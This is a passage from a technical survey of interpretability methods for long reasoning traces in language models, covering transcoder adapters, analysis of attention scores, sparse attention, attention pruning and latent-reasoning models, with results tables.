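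A transcoder can also describe what reasoning training changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They kept the reasoning model's attention, put back the base model's feed-forward blocks, and trained a transcoder T in each layer to supply the difference:

feedforward_reasoning(x) ≈ feedforward_base(x) + T(x)

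The base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's at 39.2% of positions. With the adapters, this fell to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how many features could be active at once. The adapted models also wrote coherent traces of normal length, averaging about 13,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, and usually recovered 50% to 90% of the gain in accuracy. These results are unusually good evidence that a sparse description can remain accurate over thousands of generated tokens.

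Without the adapters, the hybrid of new attention and old feed-forward blocks behaved much like the base model and wrote short answers. The changes to attention are therefore not enough to produce long traces, though they may be necessary.

A language model classified 7,000 of the adapters' 229,000 features. It labelled 8.6% of them as specific to reasoning, 37% as related to technical subjects and about 48% as related to language in general. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that training added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. But the classification relies on the texts that activate each feature, and Ma's results suggest that these texts are a poor guide to what a feature does.

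The researchers also drew an attribution graph for a point about 1,100 tokens into a trace. The model had just found the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, and its likeliest next word was "Wait". The graph showed two main groups of features behind this. Hesitation features directly promote words such as "wait" and "hmm". Template features are active only on the formatting tokens around the prompt, and they feed into the hesitation features. The researchers then removed these groups from the adapters or added them to the hybrid:

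| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| all adapter features | 5.5 |
| without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| without hesitation or template features | 0.5 |
| hybrid with template features only | 0.2 |
| hybrid with hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| hybrid with both | 8.2 |

The two groups contain 5,623 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing both cut the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy did not change on three of four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

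In the graph, neither the proposed answer nor any feature for checking it contributed much to "Wait". This suggests that the model often writes "Wait" as a learned pattern rather than because it has detected a problem, which fits the finding that resampling self-checking sentences rarely changes the answer. However, the adapters do not capture changes in attention, so the graph could miss a check that attention heads carry out.

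### Tracing why a head attends to a token

A more general limitation of standard attribution graphs is that they don't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another, which is often most of what needs explaining in a long context. Researchers treat the attention weights on a prompt as fixed so that the contributions add up. For the list "Anna 7, Ben 4, Anna", a graph could show that the predicted "7" came from the earlier "7", but not why a head attended there instead of to "4".

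Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. They use sparse autoencoders to split the states at both tokens into features, then multiply out the attention score. With fᵢ and uᵢ for the activation and direction of a feature at the query token, and gⱼ and vⱼ for one at the key token:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K vⱼ)

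Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The full sum also has terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders failed to capture. With invented numbers, the last "Anna" might produce these terms:

| Feature at the last "Anna" | Feature at the earlier token | Score for "7" | Score for "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| this is "Anna" | "Anna" came just before | 3 | 0 |
| this is a name | this is a number | 2 | 2 |
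| total | | 5 | 2 |

The second pair adds two points to both scores, so it does not help explain why the head attends more to "7". A researcher has to compare the two tokens to see this. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains individual scores but does not automatically explain the competition between tokens. A researcher can compare the lists for two candidates by hand, but a long context has many thousands of candidates.

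The method has produced causal evidence on short prompts. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". When the researchers removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted other names. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate. When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

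They also found heads that check a statement without first working out the right answer. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set does so if they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A reasoning model might check its own steps the same way, but nobody appears to have looked for such heads in a long trace.

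*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that splits the joint query-key space into a few interpretable components.

Even with such tools, a head's role on one task can be misleading. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line. They found that it also joins the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a", and replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. So a head may attend to a position because of information written there by earlier heads, rather than because of the visible word. These findings are a reason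 for caution about the retrieval and receiver heads described earlier, since researchers identified both from narrow sets of texts.

### Reducing the number of attention links

Another approach is to leave fewer links to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain a model so that most of its attention links are switched off. Each link gets a gate s that is either 0 or 1:

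output = Σⱼ sⱼaⱼvⱼ

The probability that a gate is open depends on the match between query and key. Training keeps as few gates open as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss within a set limit. After retraining on sequences of 512 tokens, OLMo-7B had 0.44% of its links still active. The 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had 0.22% with sequences of 64 tokens.

The resulting circuits are much smaller. On a copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original model. Across tasks and models, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Finding which attention links carried each edge of an attribution graph took minutes instead of hours.

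In a separate test, Llama 3.2 1B kept its ability to retrieve from 8,000 tokens with about 0.4% of its links active. It scored 0.919 on needle-in-a-haystack, compared with 0.918 for the original model, and 0.922 on finding a passkey, compared with 0.925. Draye and colleagues leave contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens for later work. If the share stayed at 0.4%, the 14-billion-parameter model at the start of this section would still have about 63 billion active links at 128,000 tokens, nearly four times as many as in its unpruned 4,208-token trace. The retrained model may also solve a task differently from the original, so finding a clear circuit in the retrained model does not establish how the original works.

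*Stream* avoids this problem because it doesn't retrain the model. It divides the text into blocks of 32 tokens. For each block of queries, it splits the earlier text into k branches, discards the lowest-scoring parts, subdivides the rest and repeats until k blocks remain. It then searches for the smallest k at which the model still writes the same next two tokens. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length.

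On traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, *Stream* removed 97% to 99% of links. In needle tests of up to 20,000 tokens with Gemma 3 1B, it removed 90% to 96%, but the path from the needle to the answer remained visible.

Matching two tokens is a weak test for a reasoning trace because many tokens are easy to predict. In the adapter study, the base model agreed with the reasoning model on 61% of tokens. If each agreement were independent, the base model would match two tokens in a row about 37% of the time. The links that *Stream* keeps may therefore be enough to continue a sentence but not to reach the answer. Rosser and colleagues also found that receiver heads were harder to identify in longer traces and that different heads stood out at different lengths.

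### Models that reason in hidden vectors

Some experimental models reason by feeding the final-layer vector at one position back in as the next input, instead of choosing a word. This leaves no readable trace, so researchers cannot resample or classify sentences.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two latent reasoning designs, Coconut and CODI, built on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. Each model used six hidden reasoning steps. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers skipped these steps, so there was little hidden reasoning to interpret.

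School mathematics did require the hidden steps. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The researchers converted each hidden vector into its ten most likely tokens and found the two products, 30 and 40, followed by their sum, 70. They found a complete known solution this way for 65% to 93% of correct answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared at most 8% of the time. For three of the four models, however, the success rate on correct answers was only 8% to 17% unless some numbers were taken from the question.

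A second method doesn't require a known solution. Researchers guess the calculation behind a hidden vector, change a number in the question, and check whether the decoded result changes as expected. For example, if the question is changed to say Carmen solved 4 crosswords, the decoded 30 should become 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could confirm a full solution for 67% of correct answers when every step had to pass three such checks, and for 93% when each step had to pass only one.

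Dilgren and Wiegreffe stress that finding a calculation in the vectors does not prove the model uses it. Both designs learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors translate so easily into numbers. A model that developed its own hidden reasoning might be much harder to interpret, especially over thousands of steps.

### Model sizes, context lengths and tasks

The next table shows how far the studies in this section reach.

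| Study | Model size | Length of text | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 70 million and 2.8 billion | up to 256 tokens | school mathematics |
| Ma and colleagues | 2 to 12 billion | 64 tokens | telling reasoning from other text |
| Kamath and colleagues | not disclosed | short prompts | copying, multiple choice, simple checks |
| Draye and colleagues | 124 million to 7 billion | 64 and 512 tokens; 8,000 for retrieval only | copying, comparing numbers, retrieval |
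| Rosser and colleagues | 1 and 1.5 billion | up to 20,000 tokens | mathematics, needle tests |
| Hu and colleagues | 7 billion | one graph at 1,100 tokens; responses of about 13,000 | mathematics and science |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 124 million and 1 billion | six hidden steps | school mathematics, logic |

Methods that explain more have been applied to shorter texts. *Stream* reaches 20,000 tokens but shows only which blocks of tokens attend to which, while the work on feature interactions explains individual attention scores in prompts of a few sentences. The adapters come closest to combining detail with length, but they cover only the feed-forward blocks of a single pair of models.

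The two Anthropic studies of Claude examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024 that does not write long reasoning traces. The company already had much stronger models when *HeadVis* appeared in May 2026. Luger and colleagues write that researchers have paid less attention to heads that work over long distances, and they call for studies of long transcripts. They also say the field still has no equivalent of the transcoder for attention layers. Google's probes for Gemini work on much longer contexts, but they don't trace how the model computed or used the information they detect.
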